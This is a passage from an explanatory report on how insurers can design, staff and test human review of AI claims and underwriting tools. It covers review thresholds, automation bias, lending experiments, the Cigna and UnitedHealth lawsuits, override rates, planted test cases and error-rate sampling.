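| Review of uncertain cases | Large volumes, if the tool's confidence is reliable | Confident mistakes |
| Sampling afterwards | Small decisions that the firm can correct later | Most individual mistakes, and harm already done |

Reviewing every decision before it takes effect makes sense for spinal surgery, but for the invented insurer it would add 120,000 reviews a year, many for small, obvious claims. People who approve hundreds of correct outputs in a row are likely to start skimming. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a handler who changes the tool's figure does not necessarily improve it. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society reminded the NAIC's working group in July 2026 that two examiners may reach different outcomes on an identical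 claim.

Reviewing only adverse decisions focuses effort on the cases where customers have the most to lose, and most of the compulsory review laws require it. But it can miss underpayments, depending on how "adverse" is defined. The invented claims tool never denies a claim, so a rule covering only denials would send none of its 120,000 payments to a reviewer, including any that were too low. A rule that also covered reduced payments would catch the low payments that the insurer had recorded as reductions, but it would still miss a household that received too little because the tool had overlooked a damaged room.

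Under the third arrangement, the tool decides cases in which its confidence is high and passes the rest to people. This uses reviewers efficiently, but it fails when the tool is wrong with high confidence. A model that assesses a roof from an outdated photograph may have high confidence because the picture is sharp. Generative AI is poorly suited to this arrangement because its hallucinations also sound confident.

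Checking a random 1% of the automatic payments afterwards would take handlers only 300 hours a year, at 15 minutes for each of 1,200 claims. If the tool underpaid 1% of households, the sample would contain about 12 of the 1,200 underpayments. Finding out why those 12 happened would do more good than correcting them, because one wrong price for floor tiles may explain hundreds of the others. Sampling also complements the review of uncertain cases, because a random sample includes claims that the tool processed with high confidence.

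A combination works best for the invented insurer. Handlers would decide every proposed denial and every claim with a high fraud score or low confidence, a group that roughly matches the current 80,000. They would also check a random sample of the other 120,000, with extra cases from the largest payments. The chatbot needs a different arrangement because nobody can review an answer before a waiting customer reads it. The firm could sample conversations afterwards and send an employee any question about whether a policy covers a loss. For AI agents, Imsirovic suggested basing the level of approval on the action, because looking up a policy is less serious than changing it or issuing a payment.

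### When a review is worth its cost

A firm that reviews uncertain cases has to decide how uncertain is uncertain enough. Let p be the chance that the tool has made a mistake in a case, L the loss the mistake would cause, c the cost of reviewing the case, and d the catch rate, meaning the share of the tool's mistakes that reviewers find and correct. A review prevents a loss only if there is a mistake and the reviewer catches it, so on average it saves p × d × L. It is worth doing when that saving exceeds its cost:

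p × d × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (d × L)

In this invented example, a review costs the insurer $12, an average mistake costs $600 and reviewers catch 60% of mistakes. The threshold error rate is 12 / (0.6 × 600), or about 3.3%. At that rate, 1,000 cases contain about 33 mistakes. Reviewing them all costs $12,000 and catches about 20 of the mistakes, which saves about $12,000, so the insurer breaks even.

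With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would fall to 12 / 600, or 2%. A firm that assumes its reviewers catch every mistake will therefore review cases with a 2.5% chance of a mistake, spending $12 on each to save an average of $9. If reviewers caught only 30% of mistakes, the threshold would rise to 6.7%. Taken literally, the formula implies that a firm with poor reviewers should review fewer cases, but it is often better to find out why they miss so many mistakes. A firm has to test its reviewers to know d, the share of mistakes they catch.

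The formula also assumes that reviewers never make a correct decision wrong. If they wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, again at a cost of $600 each, then each review of a correct case carries an expected loss of $6, and the threshold rises from 3.3% to about 4.9%.

A single threshold for all claims would be crude because L, the loss from a mistake, varies so much. With the same reviewers, a possible $60 mistake justifies a review only if its chance exceeds 33%, but for a possible $6,000 mistake the threshold is 0.33%. When reviewers are scarce, the firm should start with the cases where p × L, the chance of a mistake times the loss, is highest. These may not be the cases where the tool's confidence is lowest.

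### Where p comes from

Many predictive tools attach a confidence score to each output. A score of 98% means a 2% chance of a mistake only if the score is calibrated, that is, if about 98 of every 100 outputs with that score are right. Suppose the claims tool gives 1,000 claims a score of 98% but gets 50 of them wrong. The true chance of a mistake is 5%, well above the threshold. If the insurer trusts the score and skips the reviews, it saves $12,000 in review costs but incurs $18,000 in losses that the reviews would have prevented.

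To calibrate the scores, the firm takes a random set of past claims at each level of confidence and asks experienced handlers to decide them without seeing the tool's answer. It then uses the observed rate of mistakes at each level as p. It has to repeat this after a significant update. It should also compare groups of customers, because a score can be accurate on average but too high for, say, older houses. EIOPA lists calibration across groups as one of its examples of fairness measures.

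A fraud score needs more care because it estimates the chance of fraud, not the chance that the tool is mistaken. If a calibrated tool gives a claim a 10% chance of fraud, the chance of a mistake is 10% if the tool lets the claim through and 90% if it treats the claim as fraudulent.

### Whose loss counts

L has to include the customer's loss. When the claims tool underpays a household by $600, the insurer keeps that $600 unless the household complains. Suppose that 5% of underpaid households complain and that each complaint costs the insurer $600 (both figures are invented). Even without counting the money it keeps from the other households, the insurer would lose an average of only $30 per underpayment, and the threshold for review would be 67%. For an overpayment of the same size, the threshold would still be 3.3%. An insurer that counted only its own money would therefore direct its reviewers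 almost entirely at overpayments. A fair value for L would also include something for delay and distress, although these are hard to price.

Even with the customer's loss included, the formula does not justify reviewing every automatic payment. If 1% are too low by an average of $600, reviewing all 120,000 would cost $1.44 million and recover $432,000 for customers. Sampling is the better choice here, but the firm still owes the money to every household it underpaid and must correct any mistake that comes to light.

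Legal duties override the calculation. A Californian health insurer may not skip a clinician's review even if its tool is wrong in only 1% of proposed denials. A firm also cannot justify unlawful discrimination by showing that prevention would have cost more than the harm. The firm should first assign people to the cases that the law requires a person to review, then apply the formula to the rest.

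### How many reviewers the firm needs

The invented insurer's handlers review 80,000 claims a year. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 20,000 hours. An employee might have 1,400 productive hours a year after holidays, sickness, training and meetings, so the work needs about 14 people. At $12 a review, the annual cost is $960,000.

Fourteen people would have no spare time, and claims do not arrive evenly. A storm can bring two days' claims in one. With 15 handlers, the insurer would have about four spare hours a day, enough for 16 extra claims. A backlog of 320 claims, a normal day's intake, would then take 20 working days to clear.

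Suppose the volume rises by half, to 120,000 reviews a year, as it could after more storms or an update that makes the fraud tool flag more claims. If the insurer hires nobody, the same 20,000 hours allow 10 minutes per case. To keep to 15 minutes, the insurer would need 30,000 hours and about 21 people. Without them, it would leave 40,000 claims a year undecided. Handlers under pressure to clear the queue will probably work faster, and the easiest step to skip is opening the original file to check the tool's summary against it.

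Giving reviewers less time per case can let many more mistakes through. Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of these cases, and reviewers catch 60% of its mistakes when they have 15 minutes per case but 40% when they have 10 (both assumptions are invented). The share of cases with an uncaught mistake would then rise from 2% to 3%.

| | 80,000 reviews of 15 minutes | 120,000 reviews of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
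| Mistakes in the queue | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Mistakes caught | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Mistakes missed | 1,600 | 3,600 |

The handlers complete 40,000 more reviews and catch no more mistakes. Management reports would show that every case was reviewed and that output per employee rose, which looks like an improvement. AM Best addresses this problem in its slides by asking whether human review is "substantive given volume and time constraints". In version 5.0, the NAIC also asks insurers to state whether they cut staff when they introduced a tool that directly affects consumers.

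If the insurer cannot hire, it is better to review fewer cases properly. It could keep the 15 minutes, do the legally required reviews first and then take the cases with the highest p × L until the hours run out. Some claims that handlers used to review would then go through on the tool's output alone. That is a loss of protection, but the insurer would know which claims they were and could check a sample of them afterwards. The remaining proposed denials would have to wait for a handler, and the insurer would have to tell those customers about the delay.

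## Finding out whether reviewers catch the tool's mistakes

The staffing figures for the invented insurer are based on the assumption that its handlers catch 60% of the claims tool's mistakes. A real firm can't get this number from its records, because they show the same approval whether the output was correct or the handler missed a mistake. The firm needs to test its reviewers, and a good test is designed around the errors reviewers tend to make.

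### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a handler might approve the tool's proposed $4,000 settlement when the plumber's invoice in the same file supports $6,000. If the file had contained no invoice, the handler would have lacked the information to catch the mistake, and training about automation bias would not have helped.

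Experience gives reviewers some protection against following a tool's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 20% correctly and the very experienced ones about 46%.

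The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting good advice because it comes from a machine. A handler who has settled water damage claims for 20 years may adjust every estimate the tool makes, including the accurate ones. This can look like diligence because the handler isn't simply approving the tool's estimates.

Rare mistakes are hard to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who nearly always find nothing learn to stop looking sooner. A claims handler whose tool is right 95% of the time has a similar reason to stop early, although the study's miss rates do not carry over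 to insurance because reviewing a claims file is a different task.

Improving a tool can make its reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models how people put in less effort as the AI gets better, so that a person working with a very good algorithm can get worse results than one working with a mediocre algorithm. Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately. An insurer that upgrades its claims tool should test its handlers again, because they may no longer catch errors at the same rate.

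### Experiments with lenders

Researchers have studied loan officers much more than claims handlers, so most of the evidence for insurers comes from lending.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports one of the larger experiments on professionals, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had acted as job and loan applicants by adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a small loan to pay back. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third saw ratings from a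 "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw ratings from a generic model that favoured men and Germans.

The professionals followed the two models equally, although the researchers had warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Even when a model's output clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

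But the generic model influenced the results. Professionals who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender bias, and those with the generic model favoured men. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The reviewers ignored much of the models' useful advice and still absorbed some of the generic model's bias, a combination that is perhaps more worrying than either fault alone.

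In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants predicted loan defaults and the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of an algorithm's risk scores, which Green and Chen presented in several ways. In every case, participants could not accurately judge their own performance or the algorithm's, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. If claims handlers are similar, asking them in a survey whether they catch the tool's mistakes will reveal very little.

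*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment, with real money at stake, on 428 suppliers that sold to businesses on credit and used a credit-scoring company's model to set credit lines. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line. Their departures from the model's recommendations then grew by 18% more than those of the other suppliers, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more.

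The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Suppliers may well have information about these firms that is missing from the model. Where suppliers were competing hard for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more future orders. They may have accepted the risk deliberately, so it is hard to call every bad override a mistake. Costello sat on the credit-scoring company's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

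The closest recent evidence on day-to-day review comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. It estimates that the company earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan under the officers' decisions, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan it would have earned under the AI's recommendations.

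The officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, which the average doesn't show. They also approved credit lines about 27% larger than the AI recommended, and much of the difference in profit came from loan size. The 9% is a rough estimate because the AI's profit is hypothetical, and Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms.

The officers added more value when they used information that was hard to record in a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They added less when they asked for figures that the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues treat these requests as a sign of algorithm aversion. One officer told them, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model."

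In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised experiment in car lending in which underwriting by an algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than underwriting by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which are the cases firms usually send to a person. The underwriters were competing with the algorithm rather than checking its decisions, so the experiment does not show that human review of difficult cases is ineffective. But it suggests that a firm should check whether its reviewers are any better than the tool at the cases it gives them.

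Laboratory results are weak evidence of how often trained staff catch mistakes. Mechanical Turk workers have no training in lending and no career to protect. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment had both, but they made 12 choices about strangers in a game, and those in banking earned an average of €4.40. They could not open a file, telephone an applicant or ask a colleague. A claims handler can do all of these things and may face disciplinary action for a careless decision. Laboratory studies could therefore understate what handlers catch. They could also overstate it, because participants do not review hundreds of similar claims, as a handler may during a winter of burst pipes. The field studies avoid these problems but measure profits and defaults instead of the share of mistakes that people caught.

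### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Two American lawsuits concern whether health insurers' reviewers really reviewed anything.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks whether Cigna covers a test or treatment for the diagnosis on the bill. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), the ProPublica investigation that gave the 1.2-second figure, reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials over two months would have taken the doctors a combined 100 hours. The average does not show what a doctor did in that time, because someone who signs 3,000 denials in an hour averages 1.2 seconds per claim whether they glanced at every claim or at none.

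Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarises its case, the patients allege that Cigna denied claims in batches with "only superficial rubber-stamping by physicians". Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up payment for covered treatment and sends other claims to medical directors, who look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company says that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial.

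No court has yet decided who is right. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits, and removed three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna's evidence indicated that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. He let the others argue that Cigna had breached its duties under federal employee benefits law, and some of them pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they operated the system. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicts the plain language of the health plan. At this stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

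A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October those two asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Both sides proposed 11 January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna's response in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna has already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, so better evidence than a leaked average may emerge.

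Cigna's defence is stronger than the 1.2-second figure suggests, because a doctor can compare two codes quickly and without the patient's file. But a doctor who does only this mostly repeats the software's check, and anything that might show the denial to be wrong is in the file. Cigna also says that its doctors can and would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the treatment was necessary, which suggests that the first review often lacks such evidence.

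The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, UnitedHealth was sued by families of patients with Medicare Advantage, which is private, publicly funded insurance mainly for older Americans. The families alleged that UnitedHealth used the tool's estimates to override doctors and end payment too early. UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps inform caregivers about what a patient may need, and that medical directors decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria.

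The complaint's best-known allegation is that the tool has an error rate of 90%. This figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 reversals show that something went wrong, but we can infer almost nothing from them about the 9,980 denials that were not appealed, since patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal.

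In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law overrides them. Two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. As in the Cigna case, the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. Both insurers are therefore defending themselves against claims based on their own written promises. Any firm that tells customers a qualified person will make a decision should expect to have to prove that a qualified person made it.

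### What an override rate of 2% means

Managers often judge human review by the override rate, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the tool's output. It is easy to calculate because the claims system already records the necessary data. If claims handlers change the output in 2% of the cases they review, the tool could be nearly always right, or the handlers may have stopped paying attention. The override rate is equally consistent with both explanations.

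Let p again be the chance that the tool has made a mistake and d the catch rate, and let w be the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Then:

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × w

The firm knows the left side but none of the three quantities on the right. All the figures in the table below are invented, and each team reviews 10,000 cases.

| | Good tool, attentive reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | Very good tool, meddling reviewers |
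|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the tool | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mistakes caught | 180 | 180 | 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 20 | 20 | 150 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 840 | 200 |

The meddling reviewers double the number of wrong decisions, from 100 to 200, so their firm would do better without them. A target for overrides would make this worse, because handlers will change correct outputs to reach a 5% minimum and leave wrong ones alone to stay within a 2% maximum.

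The override rate also depends on the design of the screen. The suppliers in Costello's study departed further from the model after they received a slider, though nothing suggests that the model had got worse. If accepting a settlement takes one click and changing it takes a form and a manager's approval, the override rate may be low only because overriding takes more work.

The override rate is more useful when compared across handlers and over time. If an insurer assigns claims to handlers at random, and one handler changes none of 1,000 outputs while colleagues change about 20 each, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A sudden fall in the rate after a software update is also worth checking. Both patterns help the insurer decide where to investigate, but it still has to find out whether the handlers were right.

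### Planting known mistakes

To calculate a catch rate, the firm needs cases in which it already knows the tool is wrong. Such cases are hard to collect from ordinary work, but the firm can create mistakes itself and record which reviewers notice them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that people often cannot agree on the unbiased outcome, particularly where fairness is concerned, and that expert testimony is for now the only practical way to prove automation bias. That may be true of a hiring decision, but for many insurance mistakes, creating the error is a simpler method.

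A planted test case in insurance works much like a test that airport security has used for years. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then tells the screener that the image was a test.

Suppose the invented insurer plants 50 cases over three months and its handlers catch 30. The catch rate is 30 / 50, or 60%. With only 50 cases, luck could have moved the result a good deal in either direction. One standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval. If q is the share caught, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

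(q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With q = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives 59.3% plus or minus 13.1 percentage points, or about 46% to 72%. This range is wide enough to affect decisions. With the costs assumed earlier, a review pays for itself at an error rate of 2.8% if handlers catch 72% of the mistakes, but 4.3% if they catch 46%. If the insurer planted 200 cases and handlers caught 120, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Fifty cases are also too few to grade individuals, because each of the 14 handlers would see only three or four.

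The interval accounts for chance, but not for a mix of planted mistakes that differs from the tool's real mix. Suppose that 25 of the planted cases contain a wrong invoice total and handlers catch 22 of them, while the other 25 omit a damaged room and handlers catch 8. The 60% catch rate is an average of 88% and 32%. If omitted rooms make up 80% of the tool's real mistakes, the true catch rate is closer to 43%. The breakdown also shows the insurer what to fix, since a handler can see the invoice total on the summary screen but has to open the photographs to notice a missing room.

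Real mistakes from past complaints, appeals and audits make better test cases than invented ones, which tend to be obvious. The insurer can copy a closed claim, remove the customer's personal details and restore the tool's original wrong output. It should also include some claims the tool got right, because otherwise a handler who rejects everything would score 100%. The insurer can also use these claims to estimate w.

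The planted cases must stay rare enough that they don't change how handlers work. Fifty in three months is few enough, at one in every 400 of the invented insurer's reviews. If one case in ten were a test, handlers would expect mistakes and look harder, and the insurer would measure a level of attention that handlers wouldn't keep up after the test.

The rule that matters most for customers is never to put a false output on a live claim. A handler who misses it could underpay a real household, and correcting the payment later would not undo the worry or delay. Copies are safer, but a copy can still cause harm if other systems treat it as real. Before starting, the insurer should:

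- block payments, letters and fraud referrals for the planted cases, preferably in the systems that carry them out and not only on the handler's screen;
- replace telephone numbers and email addresses with ones that reach the test team, in case a handler contacts the "customer" or the plumber;
- keep the planted cases out of claims statistics, financial reserves and the data used to retrain the tool;
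- give someone outside the claims team a list of every planted case, and have that person confirm afterwards that all of them have been removed;
- allow for the handlers' time, since 50 mistaken and 50 correct copies take 25 hours at 15 minutes each, and real customers should not wait longer because of them.

Handlers should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. If the programme were secret, they would probably find out, and might reasonably feel that their employer had tried to trick them. Telling each handler the result soon afterwards also lets them learn whether their decision was right, which people who settle claims all day usually don't find out. Gaudeul's participants complained that they never found out either.

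Planted cases work when the right answer is clear, as with a misread invoice. If experienced handlers would disagree about the right settlement, the method works badly, because the "mistake" may only be the tester's opinion. A panel of two or three senior handlers can judge each planted case beforehand, without seeing the tool's output, and reject any they disagree on.

### What helps reviewers catch more

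An insurer with a poor catch rate has several possible remedies, but the evidence for them is uneven. Before applying one everywhere, the insurer can try it with a randomly chosen half of its handlers and use planted cases to compare the two halves. The test needs to be fairly large, because if one half catches 30 of 50 planted mistakes and the other catches 35 of 50, the difference could easily be luck.

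Having reviewers judge the case before they see the tool's answer has some of the better experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar ways of making people think, using 199 online participants who had to find healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. The effect may not be the same size among claims handlers. The method also takes time, because a handler has to assess the damage from scratch. The insurer could require it for one claim in ten and compare handlers' first estimates with their final ones. If handlers first write down $6,000 and then switch to the tool's $4,000 without finding anything new in the file, the tool is probably swaying them.

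Explanations help under certain conditions. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their disagreements more accurate. Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

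In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found in an experiment with an Asian microloan company that evaluators improved when they had both explanations and a large amount of information. The two studies share authors and a similar setting, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Gaudeul's professionals also saw how much each characteristic had contributed to a rating, but they had little else to compare the ratings with, and the generic model still influenced them. An explanation such as "low estimate because only one room is damaged" is nearly useless to a handler who can't open the photographs to check it.

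Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them information about the patient did. This offers some support for showing an insurer's reviewers the invoice and photographs beside the tool's estimate, which may help them more than a better explanation of the estimate.

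The evidence for requiring a written reason is weaker. The Chinese lender makes its officers document their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues found that officers who recorded more of what they had learned from applicants added more value. But every officer had to write something, so the study cannot separate the effect of writing from the effect of having learned more. A rule that makes handlers justify only their disagreements could even increase automation bias, because agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish a case. The insurer should require a reason whether handlers agree or disagree with the tool, at least in a sample of cases, and the reason should cite something in the file rather than just say "agree with tool".

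Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes, as they usually do. Two people who each catch 60% of mistakes would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. In the earlier example, handlers catch 88% of wrong invoice totals and 32% of omitted rooms. Even if their misses were independent within each kind, two handlers would catch about 99% of the wrong totals and 54% of the omitted rooms, or 76% overall if the two kinds are equally common. The gain will probably be smaller still if the second handler can see that a colleague has already approved the claim. A second reviewer is an expensive way to compensate for a screen that hides the photographs, and makes most sense for large or irreversible decisions.

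Giving reviewers more time helps only if they have something to examine and a reason to examine it. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value during peak hours and on working days around national holidays, which they attribute to mental fatigue. Busy periods may differ in other ways, but the finding is unsurprising. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study chose to spend less time when their AI was good. Reviewers could easily meet a minimum review time by leaving the claim open on the screen without examining it.

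Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the tool, without which the other remedies achieve little. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth's subsidiary had set its staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict estimated. UnitedHealth maintains that the tool does not decide coverage. Whatever the court concludes, such a target would leave reviewers very little room to act on a mistake, even one they saw clearly. The pressure can also be informal. Gaudeul's interviewees said they put their company's interests first when those conflicted with their own idea of fairness.

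Reviewers with authority to overrule a tool should be accountable for the results, though accountability can also make some decisions worse. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its officers on the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. Conflicts of interest, such as sharing a home town with the borrower, then harmed their decisions less, and the officers made better use of what they learned from applicants. But algorithm aversion and fatigue harmed their decisions more. An officer who will be blamed for a bad loan may rely more on their own judgment, even when the model is right. An insurer that gives its handlers more freedom to overrule the claims tool should therefore check the results on both kinds of planted case afterwards, to see whether handlers catch more of the tool's mistakes and whether they have started to overrule its correct outputs.

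## Measuring how often underwriting and claims tools are wrong

To measure how often a tool is wrong, an insurer has to compare the tool's real decisions with the right answers and count the differences. Establishing the right answer in each case is often the hardest part. Planted test cases show how many of a tool's mistakes reviewers catch, but they can't be used to measure how many the tool makes, because the insurer chose how many to plant.

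### What counts as an error

Experts who read the same file often disagree. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes an audit at one insurer, where underwriters pricing identical policies differed by a median of 55% and adjusters valuing identical claims by 43%. Senior executives in various industries had expected about 10%. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman put the claims figure higher, at about 58%, in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). With either figure, if an insurer counts its tool as wrong whenever one handler would have paid a different sum, the resulting error rate largely reflects disagreement among handlers.

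The insurer therefore needs a written standard before assessors review any files. For the invented insurer's claims tool, a payment might count as wrong if it differs from what the policy required by more than $100 or 5%, whichever is larger. The standard should also specify which information to use when judging a payment. If a householder photographed the ruined kitchen but forgot the hallway, the tool may have correctly priced the damage it was shown, but the household was still underpaid. Assessors should record this separately from a pricing mistake, because improving the model would not fix it, though a better claim form might.

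The measured error rate can depend heavily on the standard used. The US health department inspector general's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It estimates that 13.3% of their 12,273 refusals to authorise care that week were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. In one case, an insurer refused a CT scan to a patient with chest pain because its own criteria required an X-ray first, which Medicare's rules did not. Medicare officials said that insurers could add evidence-based criteria that did not contradict Medicare's, so the inspector general could not tell whether some of these denials were improper. An insurer measuring errors against its own criteria would have counted those denials as correct.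 For coverage from 2024, insurers' requirements can no longer be more restrictive than traditional Medicare's, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

To test whether a standard is clear enough, the insurer can give each file to two experienced handlers, who see neither the tool's answer nor each other's. The percentage of files on which they agree is a flattering measure. When errors are rare, two people who call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time even if they never pick out the same error. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

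κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the assessors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them calls a payment wrong. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two assessors check 200 of the invented insurer's payments:

| | Second assessor: correct | Second assessor: wrong |
|---|---|---|
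| First assessor: correct | 172 | 8 |
| First assessor: wrong | 8 | 12 |

The two assessors agree on 184 of the 200 payments, or 92%. But each calls 10% of the payments wrong, so by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Researchers often call that moderate agreement, but it leaves the error rate very uncertain. The rate is 6% if we count only the errors both assessors found, and 14% if we count every error either of them found.

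Kappa tends to fall when errors are very rare, even if the assessors are careful, so the insurer should keep the full table alongside it. A third, senior handler can decide the 16 disputed payments. If most disputes concern one question, such as how much to deduct for an old carpet, the insurer should rewrite that part of the standard and have the assessors start again.

The rule for settling disputes also affects the result. The 13.3% from the inspector general's review is a cautious estimate because one physician could confirm that a treatment was unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree before a denied treatment counted as necessary.

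### Sampling the claims nobody reviewed

Handlers at the hypothetical insurer review 80,000 claims each year because the claims have high fraud scores or the tool has low confidence in them. The handlers' corrections provide almost no evidence about the 120,000 claims that the tool pays alone, so they should not be treated as the tool's overall error rate. The tool could underpay every claim for laminate flooring with high confidence, and no handler would see one.

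*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024), a study of automated decisions in life insurance, sets aside audits of suspicious cases because, although they are good at finding errors, they over-represent cases that are likely to be wrong. To measure the error rate, the insurer needs a sample in which each of the 120,000 claims had the same chance of selection.

Suppose the assessors check a random 1,500 of those claims and find 12 errors. The estimated error rate is 0.8%, or 960 wrong payments a year. The Wilson interval, used earlier for the catch rate, runs from about 0.46% to 1.39%, so the true number of wrong payments could plausibly be anywhere from about 550 to 1,670 a year. At 15 minutes a claim, the check takes 375 hours. If two assessors check each claim, it takes 750 hours, about half of one employee's year. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the width of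 the interval, giving a range of 0.60% to 1.06% if the estimated error rate stayed the same.

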